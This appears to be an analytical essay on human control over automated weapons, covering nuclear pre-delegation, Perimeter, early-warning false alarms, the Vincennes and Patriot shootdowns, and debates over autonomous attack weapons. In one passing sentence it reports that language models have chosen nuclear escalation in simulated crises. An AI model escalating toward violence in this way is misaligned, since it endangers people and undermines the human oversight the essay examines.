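President Dwight Eisenhower delegated some of his authority to use nuclear weapons in advance, an arrangement known as pre-delegation. The 1956 policy paper *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, reproduced in The President and the Bomb, left any authorisation "given in advance" for the president to decide. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtains and publishes secret government records, he first approved instructions in the mid-1950s for using nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking US territory, and soon came to support broader instructions covering other kinds of attack.

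Eisenhower's May 1957 guidelines were the basis for the detailed instructions he approved in late 1959 (Burr 2001). A February 1957 draft, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to "necessary" weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president at once.

The instructions for Strategic Air Command, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, set three conditions for retaliation. A nuclear attack on the United States must "in fact" have occurred, the commander must have authenticated it through procedures the president had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, must be impossible. The actions the commander could then take are still classified. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander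 in Chief, Atlantic* also requires the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. No one can recall a ballistic missile, so an attack launched under the same instructions became harder to call off as missiles replaced bombers.

The public learned of this only when the National Security Archive published the documents in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In January 1961, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned the new president that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war alone. Even so, the files suggest that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept the instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. During the 1964 election, Johnson told voters that only a president could release nuclear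 weapons.

In 1968 Johnson's advisers told him that his standing instructions required commanders to strike both the Soviet Union and China with full force if he died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries was responsible. Johnson changed the instructions to allow a smaller response and to rule out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. People were to carry out these orders but had little left to judge, because instructions written years ahead can be as rigid as a computer program.

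It is unclear how many commanders held such authority. Sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements of pre-delegation still existed.

### Perimeter

The Soviet leadership also feared an attack that would kill it before it could respond. Soviet engineers began work in 1974 on Perimeter, often known in the West as the "Dead Hand", and it went on duty in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on nuclear command systems, and from the American journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

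In Yarynich's account, Perimeter worked in this order:

1. In a crisis, the top leadership or the General Staff switched the system on. In normal times it stayed largely dormant.
2. Sensors across the country looked for signs of nuclear explosions, including flashes of light, radiation, shocks in the ground and jumps in air pressure.
3. The system checked whether its links to the leadership and the General Staff still worked.
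4. If the system was on, explosions had occurred and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The crew launched command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. As they flew over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Perimeter's conditions closely resemble Eisenhower's: a confirmed attack and no contact with higher command. Eisenhower's instructions passed authority to some of the most senior officers in the country, while Perimeter passed it to a few duty officers and used sensors to determine when they received it. Its rockets then sent orders to the missiles without going through any headquarters in between.

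Accounts differ on how much those duty officers could decide. Yarynich regarded them as a real safeguard because they might refuse to launch. But the army had trained them to follow a checklist, and they would have believed that their country had just been destroyed, so they might not have seen refusal as an option. Hoffman writes that Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version with no crew, but some former officials have described a system that was automatic or nearly so. Russia's missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders do not know how the current version works.

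Yarynich also defended the system as a way to prevent a hasty launch. A leader who receives a doubtful warning, and who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, can wait to see whether any warheads arrive. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the leader trusting the system. Perimeter also did little to deter the United States while Moscow kept it secret.

### Three false alarms

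On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, and at other US command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected a missile, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a simulated attack, meant for tests and training, had entered the live warning system.

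On 3 June 1980 the number of incoming missiles on US screens jumped from zero to two and then into the hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers doubted the warning because the numbers kept changing, displays at different headquarters did not match, and the sensors showed no missiles. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a failing computer chip that had been replacing zeros with twos.

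The best-known case took place in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system showed one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, reported a false alarm to his superiors. He later said that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

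Petrov's doubt about a warning of five missiles makes sense statistically. In another invented example, a warning system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, a million days will bring, on average, ten false alarms and one real one, so an alarm has a 9% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack might be 1 in 1,000 on any day, the same alarm would be real 99% of the time. An alarm from an excellent system can therefore deserve doubt on a quiet day, though officers would find it much harder to doubt in a crisis.

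These cases show that warning systems have produced convincing false attacks, for unrelated reasons, and that officers recognised them in time. They don't show how reliable such officers are, although they are often cited as proof that human judgement prevents nuclear war. Three correct judgements out of three are statistically compatible with an error rate as high as 63%. That figure assumes the three are a fair sample, which they are not, because few people would have survived to study a mistake that started a nuclear war. The cases also provide evidence only about "never", not about "always", because no officer in them faced a real attack.

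It is also unclear how close any of the alarms came to a launch. Petrov could not launch missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Much of the officers' success came from comparing one source with another, which software can also do. Software would have had more trouble applying Petrov's other reasons unless its designers had thought of them. His reasoning that a real attack would involve more missiles would have been wrong if an enemy really had fired only five.

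### Pledges of human control

Since 2022 several governments have promised that people will stay in charge of nuclear weapons. That year the Pentagon promised in its *Nuclear Posture Review* to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain separately promised to keep "human political control" of its weapons however it used AI. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement brought in China but covered only the decision itself, while the 2022 wording also covers the information behind it. Neither text provides for inspection, and Russia joined neither.

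Congress put a version into law in December 2024, in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes it as stating that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards include the checking of messages from command authorities and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The section is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. It presupposes a presidential decision and protects the human steps that follow. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications.

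In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Members of both parties had sought a ban in 2023. The committee's wording largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators (Coons and Reed, 2026). That bill directs its prohibition at the secretary of defense and exempts anything that "another statute" allows.

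The House committee's bill was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in protest at the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the Senate committee's bill and the House-passed bill. It is unclear from the announcement whether the launch ban survived.

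### What a launch ban leaves open

A ban of this kind would not have affected the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, because people still decided how to respond to the machine-generated warnings. If AI software identifies a missile attack and gives the president an estimate of its size and the minutes remaining, the president still decides, but must rely on an assessment that nobody has time to reproduce without the software.

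In *S. 4656* (2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but the Senate committee did not adopt it. Without that ban, software could choose targets, match weapons to them and draft the options that a president sees. A president with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to come up with a different option.

American commanders already use AI in this work, though they have said little about where. In his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it analyse large streams of data.

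The pledges also do not specify the rank of the human who must decide. Eisenhower's instructions would satisfy a rule that a human must decide, since a general would have given the order. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, might also satisfy it, because a crew had to launch the rockets. A president could argue that switching on a fully automatic system in a crisis was the human decision, made a few hours in advance, just as an officer launches an autonomous weapon before any target appears. The Senate committee's wording seems to exclude that argument, since the machine would still determine whether and when to launch, but a promise of "human control" alone does not. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need to turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards through agreements with each other.

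### More automation, or less

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles were reducing the time a president has to decide to almost nothing. They said the United States should consider an AI-based system that could respond to an attack even if its leaders could not. Certain retaliation gives an enemy less reason to try to kill a country's leaders first. Yarynich's point about patience also supports their argument.

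A state can also make retaliation certain without automating it. Submarines can wait for days, a successor can take over from a dead president, and better-protected communications can carry the successor's order. Each of these gives people more time to decide, whereas an automatic response leaves the time short and removes the person from the decision.

Training data are also a problem, because no country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack. Engineers would have to train and test the software on simulations, and the 1979 alarm began with a simulation that looked real. An enemy could also try to deceive the sensors. Language models have sometimes chosen nuclear escalation in simulated crises.

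The case for using AI only for warning is stronger. Software that compares many sensors at once might have detected in seconds that the missile counts of June 1980 matched nothing on the radars. Such software would reduce false alarms without weakening detection, provided the sensors stayed independent and officers could still look at the raw data, as they did in 1979. If every sensor feeds a single model that produces one answer, officers lose the second source they used to catch the earlier errors.

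Kimball worries that forces will use the time AI saves to operate faster, at the expense of human oversight of both the decisions and the plans behind them. If software cuts the time needed to check a warning from five minutes to one, the president could have four more minutes to think. Commanders could instead require an earlier answer, so that more missiles leave their silos before the first warheads land.

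## Air and missile defence: the first machines allowed to fire, 1980s to 2003

The captain of a warship under missile attack may have less than a minute to decide, whereas a president who learns of a Russian missile attack might have ten. Many anti-ship missiles are sea-skimmers, which fly a few metres above the waves so that the curve of the earth hides them from radar until they are close. A radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at a height of 4 metres when it is about 27 km away. The missile then arrives in 90 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, or in about 32 seconds at 850 metres per second.

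The captain cannot spend all of that time deciding, because the ship's interceptor needs some of it to reach the missile. Suppose the interceptor averages 900 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. A careful captain would also want time for a second shot, including perhaps three seconds to see that the first has missed.

| Seconds after detection | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
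|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the ship | 90 | 32 |
| Latest launch for a single shot | 68 | 20 |
| Latest first launch that leaves time for a second | 56 | 4 |

The crew would have four seconds to recognise the threat from the faster missile, choose a weapon and fire. A slower missile allows time for human judgement if it comes alone. But if eight of them arrive together and an officer spends ten seconds on each, the last two decisions come too late for even a single shot.

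The US military worried about the number of attackers before it worried about their speed. According to CNAS, it began automating air defence after Japanese suicide aircraft attacked the fleet off Okinawa in 1945, and the threat of atomic bombers sped up the work. By the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE combined reports from radars around the United States and showed operators which defences could reach each intruder. Later it could send updates straight to the weapons. By the 1980s, the navy's Aegis and the army's Patriot could run the whole sequence from detection to attack.

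It helped that the intended targets were mostly machines. An interceptor that destroys a missile kills nobody, and one fired at a false radar echo is usually just wasted. The danger is that an aircraft with people in it can look like a missile or an enemy bomber.

### How Aegis and Patriot divide the decision

Aegis entered service in 1983 on cruisers built to protect aircraft carriers. Its radar follows many aircraft and missiles at once, and its computers give each one a track number, add any transponder replies and share the tracking data with other ships. Crews can choose how much of the target selection and firing to automate. In the most manual setting, people select each target and order each shot. In intermediate settings, the system prepares an attack and a person releases the weapon. In the most automatic setting, the system fires at anything that meets conditions the crew entered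 beforehand, unless someone stops it.

The navy calls such conditions doctrine statements, and they can also control labels and alerts. In July 1988 one statement on the cruiser USS *Vincennes* labelled some unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It applied to those at least 30 nautical miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The ship carried two Phalanx guns, short-range weapons that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves. One was out of order, and the crew had the other in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on.

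Patriot, which the army first fielded in 1984, does similar work on land. A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in air defence, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

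Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war the army would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works much lower, among airliners and friendly aircraft. Hawley and his colleagues found its software too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. In its first guidance, the army told crews not to use automatic mode.

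Crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds it had stopped, but the US Army was pleased and came to rely on its automatic mode after the war. The army also cut the training and experience of the crews who supervised the system.

Both automatic modes apply command by negation to a machine. The US Navy already used this arrangement between officers, because an admiral could not approve every action of ships spread over a wide area. It works only if the superior knows what is about to happen, has some basis for judging it and has time to object.

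Senior officers also decide much of what happens in an engagement before it begins. On the *Vincennes*, four earlier decisions shaped how the crew would respond to an approaching aircraft.

| Who decided | What they decided | When |
|---|---|---|
| Senior US commanders | Ships need not wait for an enemy to shoot first | After an attack on the frigate USS *Stark* in May 1987 |
| Joint Task Force Middle East | Every aircraft coming from Iran starts as "unknown assumed enemy" | In a standing directive |
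| The ship's captain | Only he or his tactical action officer may release weapons | January 1988 |
| The captain and crew | Conditions for automatic labels and alerts | Before the action |

The task force's directive had the greatest effect on what followed. Under it, the crew of a US ship would treat an airliner leaving Iran as a possible attacker until they found evidence that it was not.

### The *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

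On the morning of 3 July the *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. The *Vincennes* detected it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy".

About three minutes later, the sailor in charge of identification saw a transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and announced an F-14. Flight 655 was sending only a civilian code. According to the investigators, the sailor had selected the airliner on his screen but left his transponder equipment set to the range of the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew towards the ship, so it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

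Captain Will Rogers radioed the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching and that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The commander could have forbidden the attack, but he had no independent information. His flagship's link to the ships' shared radar picture was not working, and he had no time to check the report another way.

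The aircraft answered none of the warnings. Rogers still held fire when it was 20 nautical miles away, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

From about 15 nautical miles, the crew's reports no longer matched the Aegis recordings. A sailor repeatedly announced over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as if to attack. The system showed it climbing steadily. Rogers's adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the altitude display in front of him. Rogers, who was mainly watching the gunboats, turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet, and killed all 290 people aboard.

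The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles from the *Vincennes*, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and one of his crew thought it was a civilian flight. A calm judgement was easier on the *Sides* because the ship was not in the gunfight and the airliner was not heading towards it.

People chose Flight 655 as a target and controlled Aegis throughout the attack. In the last two minutes an operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times, and the system rejected the requests because the officer who had to authorise the attack had not completed the required steps. The crew acted on a mistaken belief despite having correct data. Navy doctors who advised the investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to that expectation.

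The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. CNAS similarly blames the overload that the ship's commanders faced and suggests that better automatic processing might have prevented the attack. That is plausible for the altitude reports, but Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever claimed it could. Crowe thought the altitude reports probably did not decide the matter, while General George Crist of Central Command thought the last one might have been pivotal. An automatic setting that fired at any "assumed enemy" approaching the ship without answering would also have shot down Flight 655, probably sooner.

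The crew's errors passed up the chain of command into Crowe's first public account, which described a diving aircraft outside its normal air corridor. The investigation contradicted both points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon disciplined nobody but promised better displays and psychological tests for Aegis operators. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude as it changed, and Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist also ordered the task force to correct its directive on aircraft coming from Iran.

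### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot software itself made the mistaken classification, and crews had learned to trust it. The system still did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriot units had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

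But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, within view of about 60 Patriot units. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software's criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Criteria based on the threat from Iraq alone could have been much tighter.

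The Tornado's transponder did not respond to the battery's signal, most likely because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

This crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. It also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry partly blamed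 training that had taught crews to fire early and trust the system. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a transponder check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

On 24 March a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at its radar, damaging it but hurting nobody. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes the attack as a response to the tracking, so a Patriot could provoke a friendly attack without launching anything. The Defense Science Board found that the main US air-defence systems did not reliably share what they detected, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

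After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until a person made them ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

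The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that was not there and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). In this case the link to headquarters worked, and an order from headquarters triggered the launch. The commanders had put a person in the loop, but he either did not know or had forgotten that his order would allow the system to fire.

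An army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews in both shootings had done what the army had trained them to do.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. The failure of a machine had led to more centralised command, which made ballistic missiles harder to stop because they often arrive before a battery can ask for permission and get an answer. In Hawley's view, the order took Patriot out of the fight, and it was luck that Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

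The Defense Science Board recommended more control for operators, along with better identification and a shared picture of the airspace. The army added checks before firing and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley, who had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, found that training was still too short and similar errors still occurred in tests.

### Has human control lost its substance?

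Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence has gradually made human control less meaningful. They catalogued 28 systems and examined accidents involving four of them, including the *Vincennes* and Patriot incidents and the shooting down of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. In their account, as engineers automated one task after another, operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it, and the work left to them became both minimal and impossibly complex. An American general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators must stay alert throughout, then judge within seconds whether the software is wrong.

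The armed forces of at least 89 countries use air-defence systems with some automation. Bode and Watts argue that this long practice has made a reduced human role seem normal, though no government openly chose that standard. They worry that this will undercut international talks on autonomous weapons, because diplomats may promise human control while armed forces already accept very little.

These accidents show how control can fail but not how often, because the cases were chosen from those that had gone wrong. The *Vincennes* fits the argument awkwardly, since its crew had plenty of control and misread correct data. The Tornado fits much better, because the crew that shot it down had the authority to refuse to fire but little information that might have led them to do so.

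Supporters of these systems usually reply that the alternative was an undefended ship or city. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had the ship's Phalanx gun on standby, and it never fired. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who insisted on supervising each shot closely. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, has said that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control, since they operate within tight limits, target munitions and let a person intervene.

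Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators of air defence systems understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation around them and are able to question the machine's choice. They do not ask armed forces to give up air defence. But nobody can question a choice about a particular missile in four seconds, so a law that required operators to be able to do so for every target would forbid some of the fastest defences.

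Those defences would remain legal if operators could instead meet the requirement when they chose the mode and the conditions for firing. The Tornado launch would still not meet it, because the crew had a minute to decide but little basis for doubting the software. This second version of the requirement seems more workable, but Bode and Watts lean towards the first because they put most weight on control at the moment of use.

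### From defence to attack

The case for automatic air defence depends on conditions that are often missing when forces search for targets. A missile's speed and course towards the ship are evidence that it is hostile, and the crew may die if they hesitate. The defended area is small, the danger may last only minutes, and the crew can return to manual control when friendly aircraft come near. Even within air defence, the rules let US Army crews respond faster to ballistic missiles than to aircraft and cruise missiles, which are slower, according to Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future*.

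An autonomous weapon that searches for the truck with the covered load has much less information to identify its target. The truck's movement does not show whether it is a launcher, and civilians may be using the same road. Waiting is risky there too, but the officer can often send an aircraft to look again. US defence leaders fielded Aegis and Patriot but decided against the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which would have hunted launchers by itself.

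The failures of automated air defence carry over to attack weapons more easily than the reasons for automating it. An attack weapon's target library can be as broad as the criteria that matched the Tornado, and the officer who launched the weapon may be as cut off as that battery was. Real targets may also be as rare as enemy missiles were over Iraq. The weapon might pass 4,000 ordinary trucks for every launcher, which is about the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles there. If its software wrongly matched only one truck in 1,000, it would pick out four trucks for every launcher.

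## The argument over whether commanders would give up the decision to attack, from 2012

In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Two days later the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive on them, which allowed such weapons if commanders and operators could still exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of the debate that followed was about law and ethics, above all whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian. A smaller debate was about the commanders' own interests, and whether leaders who had kept control of attacks for political reasons would give that control to a machine.

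People who doubt it have mostly said so in passing. Birkeland (2018), in *The Concept of Autonomy and the Changing Character of War*, thought it neither wise nor "politically palatable" to remove people from the loop altogether, because armed forces by definition act under political control. Lawrence Freedman told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that he did not expect people to let machines take offensive decisions alone, since nobody wants to take "bold decisions on the say-so of a computer". Put in order, the reasoning is:

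1. Leaders keep decisions whose consequences they will have to answer for.
2. A single attack can have such consequences.
3. An autonomous weapon decides on single attacks without asking anyone.
4. Leaders who centralise command should therefore refuse to use autonomous weapons.

These premises are not enough to support the conclusion. Lyndon Johnson controlled the bombing of North Vietnam but left most bombing in the South to his commanders, because he thought he knew which attacks might widen the war. A leader who can sort attacks this way could keep control of the dangerous ones and let machines handle the rest. The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that a leader can keep a decision only by making it when the target appears, and that a leader would lose little by refusing the weapon.

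Leaders also have to answer for deaths on their own side, which gives them a reason to want machines. Birkeland traces much of the demand for unmanned aircraft to the 1990s. After American soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993, the Clinton administration stayed out of Rwanda the next year, and in 1999 NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet over Serbia. But a remotely piloted drone protects the pilot just as well as an autonomous one, so fear of casualties is a reason to choose autonomous weapons only where remote control does not work.

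### Settings as orders given in advance

*Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay in The American Mind, argues that a leader can keep control of a decision by making it early. Its example is weapons control status, the air-defence settings of hold, tight and free. A commander who orders "weapons tight" does not approve each shot, because he or she has already made the controlling judgement by choosing that setting.

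The essay proposes the same settings for autonomous weapons. In a declared war in the Taiwan Strait, where according to the essay there would be few civilian ships and warships would be easy to recognise, a commander could choose tight or free. In central Tehran the setting would be hold, and a person would have to authorise each attack. Doctrine would allow the most permissive settings only where targets are easy to tell from civilians. Whoever chose the setting would answer for the results, as commanders of human crews do now.

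Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, similarly told the Lords committee that a commander cannot delegate legal or moral responsibility to a machine but can use judgement in "permitting automaticity", as long as the commander knows from tests how much harm the weapon might do. The retired US general David Petraeus and his co-author Isaac Flanagan also expect commanders to shift from controlling systems in battle to programming them beforehand, according to Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype*.

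If they are right, autonomous weapons could extend central control further down the chain of command than radio did. An order to human crews passes through several ranks, and people at each rank interpret it. In July 1988 the captains of the *Vincennes* and the *Sides* watched the same airliner and reached opposite conclusions about it. Software with the same setting on both ships would have applied the same test. A president could forbid attacks within 20 km of a border, and no lieutenant could interpret the rule loosely. But a bad setting would cause the same mistakes in every copy of the software until somebody changed it.

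The analogy has two weaknesses. Even with a setting in force, a human crew still judges each target. Commanders' long experience with these settings also shows that they are willing to govern attacks in advance, but not that software can make the judgement the crew used to make.

The other weakness matters more to the conflict argument. The essay would give machines more freedom where targets are easy to recognise, but leaders centralise because of what an attack might lead to. In October 1962 Kennedy and his advisers knew what the tanker *Bucharest* was, and they still wanted to decide themselves whether to stop it. A Chinese destroyer in the Taiwan Strait is also easy to recognise, and sinking it might be the most dangerous thing a president ever does. The commander could choose hold there for political reasons, but the machines would then have little freedom in the essay's own example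 of where they should have it.

### What refusal costs

In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, Payne (2015) accepts that having a person check a machine's choice slows the machine down, and that the delay is sometimes worthwhile because losing a robot is better than killing the wrong people. But Payne calls pausing for guidance from above "a poor strategy" against an enemy whose machines respond by themselves. Michael Saxon warned the same year that a force that kept people in its decisions might find its machines "hopelessly outmaneuvered and quickly destroyed". Jamming creates similar pressure to let machines act alone. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz called it an "absolute necessity" for some weapons to be able to finish an attack after losing their data link.

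None of this disproves the premises. It sets a cost against them, and an invented example shows how a leader might weigh the two. Suppose that one autonomous attack in 500 is one the leader would have forbidden, and that each such attack sets the leader's aims back as much as missing 200 missile launchers. Leaving the weapon alone then costs an average of 200 ÷ 500, or 0.4 launchers, per attack. Asking for approval costs whatever share of the launchers escapes during the wait. The leader should let the weapon act alone when

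**share of targets lost by asking > chance of a forbidden attack × cost of that attack**

| Situation | Lost by asking | Cost of not asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good links, slow enemy | 0.1 | 0.4 | Ask |
| Jammed links | 0.6 | 0.4 | Let the weapon act |
| Jammed links, and a forbidden attack costs as much as 1,000 launchers | 0.6 | 2 | Ask |

The leader fears a mistake equally in the first two rows, and only the links differ. In the last row, no delay could justify letting the weapon act, because asking can lose at most every target. A president who thinks an attack might start a nuclear war is in roughly that position.

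The calculation assumes that the person who reviews an attack would catch every mistake. Reviewers can miss mistakes, as they did when they approved a strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, thinking it was a Serbian arms agency. Review then prevents less damage than the calculation assumes. If reviewers catch only half the mistakes, asking them prevents half the damage, and the leader should let the weapon act without asking once waiting loses more than 20% of targets, instead of 40%.

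For many years, armed forces behaved as the conflict argument predicts. CNAS's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) asked why, if autonomous weapons were so valuable, states had built so few. It identified only one weapon in use that could search a wide area for targets and attack them, Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, although the technology was several decades old.

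Reluctance to give up the decision could explain this, but so could a lack of need. The American drones of that period flew where enemies could seldom shoot at them or jam them, and it was easy to ask a person to decide. The record up to 2014 fits both explanations. The way to tell them apart is to look at what armed forces do when communication links fail, as they have in Ukraine since 2022.

### Orders that leave things unsaid

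Mission command requires subordinates to understand what their superior wants and act on it when the orders no longer fit. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, thought the secret of the German system lay "in what's unstated or not communicated to one another". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes him and concludes that a machine's actions must follow the commander's intent as well as its code, and that the conditions for aborting an attack must be clear.

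Birkeland contrasts the American definition of autonomy, acting without human input, with a British one that required a system to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". A weapon that meets only the American definition follows its settings without understanding a commander's intent. It would work poorly under mission command, but it might suit a leader who wants weapons to behave predictably.

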